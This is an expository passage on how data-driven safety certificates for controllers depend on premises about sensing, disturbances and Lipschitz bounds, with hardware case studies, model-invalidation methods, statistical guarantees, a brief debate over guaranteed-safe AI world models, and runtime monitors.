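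The statistical method requires upper limits on the mean and variance of the noise instead of a maximum, and it assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it. A gust that lasts many steps violates the independence assumption even if its variance is within the limit. Lavaei suggests estimating the limits by repeating the same commands from the same starting state. The spacecraft example uses more than a thousand such runs, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real machine.

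*Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) finds a similar advantage for statistical bounds when the noise is in the measurements. It tries to certify the stability, not the safety, of a simulated network that switches between three unknown layouts. An earlier method assumes a maximum measurement error of 0.1 and adds a penalty proportional to it. More data do not reduce this penalty, so the method never certifies the network. The paper's new bound does so after about 7,500 samples. In that test, the new bound uses no information about the size of the errors, but it relies on starting states drawn evenly from all directions, so that errors that hide instability in some samples exaggerate it in others.

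They also compare a direct method, which looks for a certificate that fits every sample, with an indirect method, which first fits a model to the data. With normally distributed errors, the direct method needs about 2,200 samples and the indirect one about 800. When one reading in 250 has an error about a thousand times larger than usual, the direct method gives no useful result, but the indirect method still succeeds because it discards the samples that fit its model worst.

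Discarding these readings is reasonable because the errors affect only the measurements, not the network. If the outliers were real gusts acting on a vehicle, discarding them would remove the events that a disturbance bound has to cover.

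## What happened when verified controllers ran outside their models?

Researchers have tested most of the guarantees described so far only in simulation, often with the same equations as the proof. In *Case Study*, however, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved that several neural controllers would steer a small racing car safely along a corridor, then used them to drive the car in a real corridor of the same dimensions. About a third of the verified controllers' runs ended in a crash when the corridor's reflective surfaces were exposed.

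### The racing car and its proof

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car. In the experiment it ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and the controller only steered. The controller's only input came from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the team gave most of its controllers 21 because verification gets exponentially harder as rays are added. The team trained twelve 21-ray controllers, six with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a more stable variant.

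The proof used two models. The first, a bicycle model, treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and here also ignores sideways slip. The second is an ideal LiDAR that reports the true distance to the wall along each ray. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ. For a wall 1 metre away, a ray at 60° gives a reading of 2 metres.

The team set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the corridor would drive for seven seconds, including one turn, without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. A tool called Verisig computed a set containing every state the car could reach. To keep the approximation error small, the team divided the strip into slices at most 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each separately, which took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours per slice.

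Verification succeeded for seven of the twelve controllers. The other five were unverified because four ran out of time and the tool crashed on one, not because anyone had found a dangerous path. Only about a tenth of the computing time went to the network. Most of the rest went to the car and the LiDAR, because the tool has to follow a separate case for each wall that a ray might hit.

### Results of the 240 runs

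The real corridor had reflective surfaces. When a ray bounced off one, the LiDAR reported no obstacle in that direction. The team drove each controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3 metres in the proof.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
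|---|---|---|
| Verified, DDPG (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verified, TD3 (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Unverified, DDPG (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Unverified, TD3 (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All verified (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| All unverified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Exposing the surfaces raised the number of crashes from 11 to 44 in 120 runs. The car, the controllers and the corridor's shape were the same in both conditions, so the false assumption was about sensing. Some LiDAR faults remained even with the surfaces covered, and the researchers blame them for the crashes in that condition too.

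The data provide much less evidence about whether verification helped. With the surfaces covered, verified and unverified controllers did almost equally well (91% and 90%), so the good result can't be attributed to the proof. With the surfaces exposed, the rates were 67% and 58%, a difference of about one standard error if every run is independent. Runs with the same controller are probably not independent, so this is closer to a comparison of seven controllers with five.

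The training algorithm made a much larger difference. With exposed surfaces, TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Five of the seven verified controllers came from TD3, which explains the verified group's small lead. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones did worse than the unverified ones. The samples for individual controllers are also small, and ten safe runs out of ten are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

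During verification, the two verified DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, while the TD3 controllers passed with slices of 0.5. Ivanov and his co-authors suggest that a controller that needs finer slices may be more sensitive to changes in its inputs, and the two DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of 20 exposed runs.

The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. Four controllers were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real corridor with exposed surfaces, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. Even after identifying the fault, the researchers could not train a controller that withstood it.

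### Adding the missing rays to the model

Two later projects used the recordings from these runs to replace the ideal LiDAR with something more realistic.

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) measured how badly controllers could fail instead of trying to prove them safe. They simulated six controllers 50,000 times with each of three LiDAR models: a nearly ideal one, one that drops five random rays for a whole run, and a neural network trained to imitate the real scans. For each run, they recorded how far the car stayed beyond the required distance from the walls, or how far it fell short.

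With the nearly ideal LiDAR model, nine runs in ten had at least 4 to 9 centimetres to spare, depending on the controller. With the imitated scans, the worst tenth of runs fell short by at least about 5 to 12 centimetres. A team that used the nearly ideal model to pick the safest controller would have picked the one that fell short by the most with the imitated scans.

Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that the risk in one system is at most the risk in another plus a bound on how far their paths diverge. The bound is correct but loose. For the best controller, it allows a shortfall of 81 centimetres where the simulations gave about 5. Using it for a real car also requires knowing how far the real path can diverge from the simulated one.

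Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) returned to formal verification in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They used 115 real runs to train a network that predicts which LiDAR rays will disappear at each position and heading, and their LiDAR model sets those rays to the maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, tries to restore the clean scan before it reaches the controller. They then verified one of the 2019 controllers, together with the denoiser, against this model of the faulty LiDAR. The proof required 8,236 slices, which took an average of three hours each, or about 2.8 years of processor time in total.

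Waite and colleagues replace the false premise with a more plausible one, that rays disappear where their network predicts. The network predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans, measured on its own training data. It also overestimated the safety of the worst controller, which was safe in 29% of simulated runs but in none of the real ones. Waite and colleagues describe this controller as verified, but in 2019 it was one of the four whose verification ran out of time. They left a hardware test of the newly verified system to future work.

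Proofs of this kind usually assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

### Robot arms and what they can see

Researchers usually rely on a safety filter when a network is too large to verify. Several teams ran learned controllers behind such filters on real robots in 2025 and 2026, but few counted how often safety failed. *FAITH* (2026), for example, presents a humanoid with a learned filter but reports no safety statistics from the hardware and claims no formal guarantee.

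In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a CBF filter on a small robot arm controlled by the π0.5 network. A camera locates a hazard, such as a bottle, and the filter is meant to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from an ellipsoid drawn around it. While the arm worked, someone carried the hazard across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The filter very probably helped, but the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 4% to 46%.

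These three contacts do not contradict the theorem, because its premises did not hold. As Agarwal explains, the theorem requires a stationary hazard, exact knowledge of the state and geometry, a safe starting point and commands that the filter can update continuously. The real filter estimates the hazard's shape once, tracks its position at intervals and holds each command until the next step. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the filter passes on the network's original command. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

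Simulations show how much of the remaining risk comes from sensing. In each episode the hazard moved 300 millimetres, and the episode counted as a collision if anything pushed the hazard more than a millimetre off course.

| What the filter knew about the hazard | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0 |
| Position at the start only | 30.3 |
| Estimated shape, tracked motion | 22.4 |
| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.2 |
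| True shape and true motion | 18.4 |

Perfect knowledge of the hazard would have removed only about 4 of the 22 percentage points. The other 18 must have different causes, such as the filter's approximate model of how the arm's links move and the lack of any safeguard for the elbow or upper arm. Agarwal does not measure these causes separately.

Out-of-date information can make a filter almost useless. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, simulated a similar arm among moving obstacles. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the collision rate was 76% without a filter, 71% with a filter that used the obstacles' starting positions, and 27% with one that updated the positions at every step. The filter that didn't update had perfect information at the start, and its calculations remained correct for the starting positions, but the obstacles had since moved.

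Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of simulated episodes, although they say a filter covering the whole arm should in principle prevent all collisions. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors never observed, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts in the simulator that stopped the arm from following its commanded velocities. They also ran the filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The barrier function h stayed positive throughout the trial they plot, but they report no collision rate for the real arm. A positive h is also limited evidence of safety, because the filter computes h from its own map, and an obstacle missing from the map would not lower it.

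An experiment can also satisfy the sensing assumption artificially. The quadrotor in *Policy Library CBF* (2026) flew among 10 to 12 moving obstacles that existed only in software, and the filter received their exact positions and velocities. This tested the filter's model of flight but not obstacle detection.

### Robots that do not move as commanded

A walking robot never follows a commanded velocity exactly. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking for each of two humanoid controllers and trained a model to predict the difference between the commanded and actual motion. Their filter then requires

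E[h(next state)] ≥ αh(current state),

where E is the expected value under the learned model and α is between 0 and 1. A theorem converts this into a limit on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps.

The theorem also requires a limit on the variance of h at each step and a limit on how far h can fall below its expected value. The team set the variance limit to the largest value in the recordings and derived the other limit from the longest footstep. The true variance could exceed the largest recorded value. The recordings also contain only unfiltered commands, and the filter may send different kinds of commands to the robot.

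The team covers a longer walk by adding up the risks of successive short periods, each lasting a tenth of a second in their simulations. If the permitted risk were 0.1% per period, the total would reach 60% after one minute, too high to be a useful guarantee. On the real humanoid, the filter steered the robot around obstacles and pedestrians. With a conventional filter that ignored the walking errors, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. The team does not report the number of trials or collisions, and it proves the result only for a single obstacle.

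In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a wheeled robot using a learned barrier function as a safety filter completed all ten runs through randomly placed obstacles, while planners without the filter completed between two and seven. But Derajić, who describes the same filter, reports that the function's value sometimes became slightly negative, perhaps because of model error or measurement noise. The robot was then outside its predicted safe set, where the safety guarantee no longer applied. It avoided a collision because the designers had left a margin between the safe set and the obstacles.

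### Certificates that cover only part of the system

A robot can have a high verified safety rate and still crash often. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates every command that a navigation network could give if each sensor reading were wrong by up to a fixed amount. The safety rate is the share of tested states at which all these commands stay within set margins. In simulation, a controller trained with a standard algorithm had a safety rate of 98.4% but collided in 15% of runs, while another with a rate of 97.4% collided in only 4%. The rate is based on the network's commands rather than the robot's motion, so it does not account for problems such as an actuation delay, which leaves the commands unchanged. The researchers also ran their own controller, which had the highest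 safety rate, on a real wheeled robot and report that it transferred successfully.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, certify the whole closed loop, but statistically and in a simulator. For example, if 459 random simulated runs contain no violation, the violation rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence. This bound applies to the simulator's mix of starting states and disturbances, and a real robot may face a different mix. They train each controller in stages, enlarging the region over which it passes the test, and report that final-stage controllers transferred better to a physical cartpole and quadrotor than first-stage ones. This suggests that a larger verified region predicts better transfer, although the final-stage controllers had also had more training.

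### Finding the cause of a collision

A hardware collision alone is not enough to identify which premise failed, or whether any did. One way to find out is to repeat the situation in the simulator. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes a quadrotor controller, with no certificate, that was safe in 41% of simulated flights but only 25% of real ones. The paper also reports that in a simulated replay starting just before a real collision, the same controller avoided the obstacle, which points to a difference between the simulator and the real world.

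In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), small quadrotors flew without a safety filter, using controllers that had learned to imitate one. Two of them touched in a narrow opening. The recorded commands had directed them towards each other until they met, so following the commands more accurately would not have prevented the contact.

Sometimes the assumption that fails is about how another agent behaves. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that had to avoid a small drone. One of the filters tested was computed with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, using a model in which the drone kept a constant heading and speed. When the real drone turned into the robot's path, the two collided. A filter trained to allow for a wider range of disturbances avoided the collision.

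### Safe following distances for cars

Automated cars depend on similar assumptions about other drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns them into rules such as a minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

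Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The required distance is 40.4 metres. If a slippery road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs 58.8 metres. At the original distance, it would hit the stopped front car at 10.5 m/s, although it had followed the rule exactly.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast raised this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Braking depends on road friction, slope and curvature, which can change during a stop. Assuming the worst values everywhere would force cars to leave impractically large gaps. The three authors propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits. The proof then holds within a category, provided the car has correctly recognised the category.

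The standards body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for assumptions of this kind, in 2022. It lists what a safety model must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not set the numerical limits or specify how much grip an automated car's own tyres have.

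## Can data confirm a structural premise, or only refute it?

A single observation can refute most structural premises, but no finite number of observations can prove them, because they cover all states and all times. For example, a following-distance rule might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². One reliable recording of a car braking at 9 m/s² refutes that premise, but a million recordings below 8 m/s² don't prove it, because it applies to every car on every road, including cars that nobody has built yet.

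Data cannot even refute some premises. A measurement could disprove that the plant's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.1, but not that the constant is finite, because any finite set of noise-free readings at different states fits some finite constant. Capone and colleagues' guarantee gives no values for its rate bound or its RKHS bound, so no measurement can contradict either one. The control-affine form is an exception, because three exact readings at one state can refute it even though it contains no number.

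### How engineers refute a model

Control engineers call the search for such contradictions model validation or, more accurately, model invalidation. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, worked with models from robust control, which designs controllers for a whole family of possible plants. Such a model has nominal equations and two unknown error terms, each with a size limit. The signal w represents noise and disturbances, and the perturbation Δ changes how the plant itself responds.

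The test is whether any w and Δ within their limits would reproduce the recorded data exactly. If none would, the data refute the model. Otherwise the data are consistent with the model, though a future experiment may still refute it. Smith and Doyle conclude that "strictly speaking it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". They add that when no experiment so far has refuted a model, an engineer gains some confidence in it but little hard information.

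For many robust-control models, Smith and Doyle's test becomes a quadratic optimisation problem. It needs signals of limited energy and frequency-domain measurements, and they admit that these requirements restrict the choice of experiments. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) uses ordinary recordings over time instead. Its test reduces to convex feasibility problems or linear programmes, which computers solve reliably.

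Prajna (2003), in *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation*, extends the idea to nonlinear models with uncertain parameters. The method looks for a function of state, parameters and time whose existence proves that the model could not have produced the data. Suppose a model says that full braking takes off between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s every second, and the speed sensor is accurate to 0.01 m/s. A vehicle measures 2.00 m/s, brakes fully for one second and then measures 1.20 m/s. Take

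B = v + 0.9t.

In the model, v falls by at least 0.9 m/s each second, so B can never rise. But the readings put B at no more than 2.01 at the start and at least 1.19 + 0.9 = 2.09 at the end. No path in the model fits both readings, so the data refute it. If the final reading had been 1.10 m/s, B need not have risen, and the data would not refute the model.

Researchers later used the same kind of function to prove safety, replacing the second reading with the set of accident states. In both uses, B proves that the model cannot reach a given set of states. If the plant has been observed in that set, the model is wrong. Otherwise, the proof can serve as a safety claim about the plant, though the claim is only as reliable as the model.

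### A test of two premises at once

A refutation shows that some assumption in the model is false, but it may not show which one. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, assume that an unknown function's slope never exceeds L and that no reading is wrong by more than e. They then keep every function that fits the data under both assumptions. If no function is left, at least one assumption is false. Otherwise they call the assumptions "validated", but note, citing the philosopher Karl Popper, that future data may still invalidate them.

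For a plant with a single output, the test is an inequality for each pair of readings:

|y_i − y_j| ≤ L|x_i − x_j| + 2e.

This inequality is a rearrangement of the earlier noise-corrected estimate of the largest slope. If any pair breaks it, L or e is too small. If every pair satisfies it, at least one function fits all the readings for that L and e, such as the highest one the data permit, which at each x equals the smallest value of y_i + e + L|x − x_i| over all i.

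Suppose a team measures deceleration under full braking at four speeds and reads 1.00 m/s² at 1.0 m/s, 0.94 at 1.1 m/s, 0.90 at 2.0 m/s and 0.70 at 3.0 m/s. The first two readings differ by 0.06 m/s² although the speeds are only 0.1 m/s apart. With L = 0.2 and e = 0.01, the inequality allows a difference of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.04, so the readings refute this choice of L and e. Raising either L to 0.4 or e to 0.02 would make the inequality consistent with all four readings.

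In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, Novara plots the smallest slope bound that the data do not refute for each noise bound. The table gives points on that curve for the four braking readings. Its last column gives the minimum braking that each pair of bounds would guarantee at 4 m/s, an untested speed.

| Noise bound e (m/s²) | Smallest L that fits | Speeds of the readings that set it (m/s) | Guaranteed braking at 4 m/s (m/s²) |
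|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 and 3.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.0 and 3.0 | 0.85 |

Plotted against e, the curve falls steeply until e reaches about 0.022, then more gently, and reaches zero at e = 0.15. The data refute all pairs below the curve but none on or above it. At e = 0.15, even a constant deceleration of 0.85 m/s² fits the data.

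All six rows pass the same test on the same data, yet the guaranteed braking at 4 m/s ranges from 0.10 to 0.85 m/s². A team that attributes the scatter to instrument noise gets the more optimistic certificate. If the team then measures 0.50 m/s² at 4 m/s, that refutes the last three rows. But a team that had chosen a noise bound of e = 0.05 and L = 0.10 could fit all five readings by raising only L to 0.15 or only e to 0.10.

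Smith and Doyle describe the same ambiguity in robust-control models, where an engineer can attribute the entire mismatch to either noise or the perturbation. They say engineers run many experiments to try to separate the two. Repeated readings at one speed help because the slope term in the inequality is then zero. If two readings at 2 m/s differ by 0.04 m/s², the noise bound e must be at least 0.02 m/s², whatever L is. The readings don't give an upper bound on e, and the lower bound assumes that nothing else, such as the temperature of the brakes, changed between them.

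Milanese and Novara suggest using outside knowledge, such as the accuracy of the instruments, to choose among the values that the data have not ruled out. They suggest estimating the slope from the data or from a fitted neural network, but these estimates can miss steep regions between samples.

Comparing new data with old can test a third premise, that the plant has not changed. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) uses earlier recordings, a Lipschitz constant and noise bounds to compute upper and lower limits on the unknown function at every state. A solver then checks whether a new recording could fit between those limits under any noise the bounds allow. If it could not, the recording came from a different system. A fit does not confirm that the system is unchanged, because the limits also admit behaviour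 that the original system could never produce.

With e = 0.02 and L = 0.2, the first four braking readings imply a deceleration of between 0.78 and 0.82 m/s² at 2.5 m/s, so a new reading there should lie between 0.76 and 0.84. A reading of 0.70 could mean that the brakes have worn, or that L or e was too low all along. Jin et al. attribute such a reading to a change in the system because they hold the other two premises, L and e, fixed.

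When the Lipschitz constant is unknown, it is estimated from the noisy recordings. A result from statistical learning theory is used to argue that the estimate is right with high probability. If the estimate is too low, however, the limits are too tight, and the test can reject a recording that the original system did produce. A refutation is therefore no more reliable than the premises behind it, including the accuracy of that estimate.

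### What a few queries can confirm

Data can confirm a weaker claim, for example that a function is Lipschitz except on a small share of its inputs. Computer scientists call checking such claims property testing. A function on a finite grid is ε-far from Lipschitz if making it Lipschitz would require changing its value at more than a fraction ε of the grid points. A tester checks the function's value at a few points. It must accept a Lipschitz function and, with high probability, reject one that is ε-far. It may accept or reject any other function.

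Testing whether a function is close to Lipschitz, rather than exactly Lipschitz, takes far fewer measurements. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) presents a tester that needs on the order of (n log k)/ε queries for n variables with k values each. For six variables with 1,024 values each and ε = 0.01, that is about 6,000 queries times a constant, on a grid of about 10¹⁸ points. The tester never rejects a Lipschitz function, so a rejection proves that the function isn't Lipschitz. An acceptance is only evidence that the function could be made Lipschitz by changing fewer than 1% of its values, or up to about 10¹⁶ points.

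A small share of bad states can cause a crash. Suppose a braking computer's lookup table divides speeds from 0 to 2 m/s into 1,000 equal bands, and the entry for 1.000 to 1.002 m/s is missing, so the brakes do nothing in that band. Correcting that one value in a thousand would make the braking function constant, so a tester with ε = 0.01 may accept it. But a vehicle that starts at 2 m/s slows to 1.002 m/s and then hits the wall at that speed on every run, because it cannot stop without passing through the faulty band.

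Other testers define the distance differently. *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (2012) weights each input by its probability. This suits a designer who cares about typical behaviour, but violations at rare inputs, such as those in an emergency stop, count for less. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) describes a tolerant tester, which also has to accept functions that are nearly Lipschitz. It distinguishes functions that need changes at no more than a fraction ε of inputs from functions that need changes at more than a fraction 2.01ε.

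None of these testers could run on a vehicle without changes. They require an exact answer at any state queried, including states where a measurement would be dangerous, and their results don't cover what happens between grid points.

### Assuming less about the plant and more about the sampling

Certificates can make a similar trade by guaranteeing safety in nearly every run instead of always. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of extending a guarantee from observed to unobserved behaviour. Some methods use a Lipschitz constant or another structural property, such as monotonicity. Others use statistics, and these can often do without a detailed premise about the plant.

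The simplest statistical method is to test the finished system. Suppose the vehicle makes 3,000 independent stops and never touches the wall. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.0998%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the general rule for k failures in n runs, in which ε is the bound on the failure rate and 1 − δ is the confidence:

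Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) εʲ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. To get the bound down to one in a million, the team would need about three million stops without a failure.

The calculation has no term for the brakes, so the bound would hold even if they were non-affine, discontinuous or slow. It requires independent runs and the same mix of conditions in deployment as in the test.

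Conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to a measured quantity instead of a pass or a fail. It works much like the earlier calculation for the largest recorded disturbance, except that the limit need not be the largest value. Suppose the team records the strongest gust in each of 3,000 independent stops, keeps these recordings out of the design work and takes the eleventh-strongest gust as its limit. It can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of future stops will bring a stronger gust. Data can therefore support a disturbance bound that covers nearly all stops, but not one that covers all of them.

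Both methods set data aside, which leaves less for the design. Pick-to-Learn avoids this. It feeds a few recordings to any design algorithm, checks the result against the rest, adds the recording with the worst violation and runs the algorithm again. It stops when no remaining recording shows a violation. If the design needed only 20 of 3,000 recordings, the other 2,980 have in effect served as a test. The fewer recordings the design needed, the tighter the bound on its failure rate. Paccagnan and colleagues apply the method to four kinds of control problem in numerical experiments. The method does not require knowing the data's distribution, but it assumes that the data points are independent and all come from the same one.

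Structural premises tend to return when the method has to certify more than a pass rate. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural barrier certificate on whole recorded journeys from random starting states. Their guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC): with a chosen confidence, the chance that the certificate's conditions fail on a new journey is below a stated figure. But a recording contains the state only at certain instants, and the plant might do something unsafe between them. To cover the gaps, they tighten the certificate's condition by

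d = t̄ M_f (M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here t̄ is the longest time between samples, M_f is the plant's greatest speed of change, and L_f is its Lipschitz constant. M_B and L_B are the same two bounds for the certificate's slope. With t̄ = 0.01 seconds, M_f = 2 and the other three constants equal to 1, the margin d is 0.06, but it should be 0.24 if L_f is really 10. Faster sampling makes the margin smaller, which limits the harm a wrong L_f can do.

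MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) use conformal prediction in *CPED-NCBFs* to check a neural CBF learned from expert demonstrations. They score the barrier conditions at random states and compute a margin that, with high confidence, covers nearly all such states. They still assume a known control-affine plant with Lipschitz dynamics. Their guarantee concerns a share of states rather than journeys, so a vehicle like the one with the faulty lookup table could pass the check and still crash. Because they retrain the network when the margin shows violations, the theorem covers the final network only if they test it on fresh states.

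Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, replace knowledge of the disturbance with independent samples of it. One of their methods looks for a function h that satisfies

h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x)

at every safe state x and for every sampled disturbance d, where f gives the next state and γ is between 0 and 1. Statistical learning theory then bounds the chance that a new disturbance breaks the inequality. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and needs no Lipschitz constant, but f must be known exactly. As in Lavaei's statistical method, the disturbance at each step must also be independent of earlier ones, so neither a long gust nor an error in f qualifies.

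Wu and colleagues also question the proofs behind some earlier sampling-based guarantees. Those proofs take an inequality that holds for a function fixed in advance and apply it to a function selected using the data. That step needs separate justification, because the selected function may be the one that happens to look best on the sample.

### Is a matching test easier to check than a Lipschitz bound?

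The premise that test runs are independent and representative of service is in some respects easier to check than a Lipschitz bound, because engineers can choose and record test conditions. In a simulator, a random number generator makes the runs independent. On the road, a team can log how often the surface is wet. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 test stops were on wet roads, but 15 of the first 500 stops in service are. If service had the same mix as testing, about 5 of those 500 would be wet, and the chance of 15 or more would be below one in a thousand. The team has learned within 500 stops that the test conditions don't represent service. An error in a Lipschitz bound could go unnoticed for years if it occurs at a state the vehicle hasn't reached.

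The team can also calculate how much a mismatch could raise the failure rate. If no combination of conditions is more than M times as common in service as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most M times the original bound. In a winter when half of all stops are wet, M is about 50, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%, provided the mix of conditions within wet stops and within dry stops stays the same. If a condition never occurred in the test, such as ice, there is no finite M, and the test gives no bound for that condition.

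The match between test and service conditions is itself a premise that data can refute but never fully confirm. A log that records rain but not tyre wear cannot show that the tyres in service are older than those in the test. Last month's log also cannot show for certain that the match will hold next month.

A statistical guarantee also applies only to the controller that was tested. If the team retrains that controller, the vehicle may visit different states, so the team has to repeat the 3,000 runs. A correct Lipschitz bound on the brakes would still hold with any other controller.

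Independent runs on hardware require resetting the plant to its starting conditions. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) states this assumption explicitly. Drones and driving robots can usually be reset, at least during training, but a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. The paper's method learns how a randomly disturbed system moves while keeping the risk of each experiment low. It also needs smooth dynamics, upper bounds on RKHS norms and one control that is known to be safe.

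Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider such prior knowledge a reasonable minimum, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, under which learning requires prior assumptions. When the norms are unknown, they suggest overestimating them, which slows exploration. Overestimation also kept many SafeOpt runs from starting.

### Can anyone validate a model of the world?

A similar question divides researchers who want mathematical guarantees for advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model therefore has the same role as the equations and structural premises in a vehicle's certificate.

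Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model precisely enough for a proof, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough either.

The first point is already part of the proposal, which defines its guarantees relative to the world model and requires that model to represent its own uncertainty. The second point is stronger, but how strong depends on the application. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, was aimed at bounded uses such as balancing an electricity grid. Grid operators constantly measure load and frequency, so they have many chances to catch a false prediction.

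Allowing for uncertainty does not settle the dispute, for the same reason that raising L or e does not settle which braking model is right. A world model with wide allowances will fit almost any data but may certify hardly any action as safe, just as a disturbance bound of 1 m/s² left no approaching vehicle with a safe state. A model with narrow allowances can certify more actions and is easier to refute, but refuting it requires observing a situation where it is wrong. For an AI system that could affect a whole society, the situations that matter most may be ones that nobody has observed or could safely create as a test.

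## Can a running system notice a failed premise in time?

A runtime monitor can compare a model with the system's motion while the system runs. This is a smaller task than checking the model at every state in advance, which nobody can do, because the monitor only needs to check the states the system visits. If a vehicle's brakes judder only at 30 m/s and the vehicle never exceeds 2 m/s, the premise about its brakes is false but harmless. The monitor must also detect a false premise while the vehicle can still avoid an accident, which is harder.

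### Deriving the check from the proof

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive a monitor from the safety proof, which shows that every run of the model from a permitted starting state stays safe. The monitor checks whether at least one run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. If so, the safety proof also covers the new state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in a study of the RSS driving rules. A theorem prover turns this check into an arithmetic formula beforehand and proves the formula correct, so the onboard computer only has to evaluate it with the measured values.

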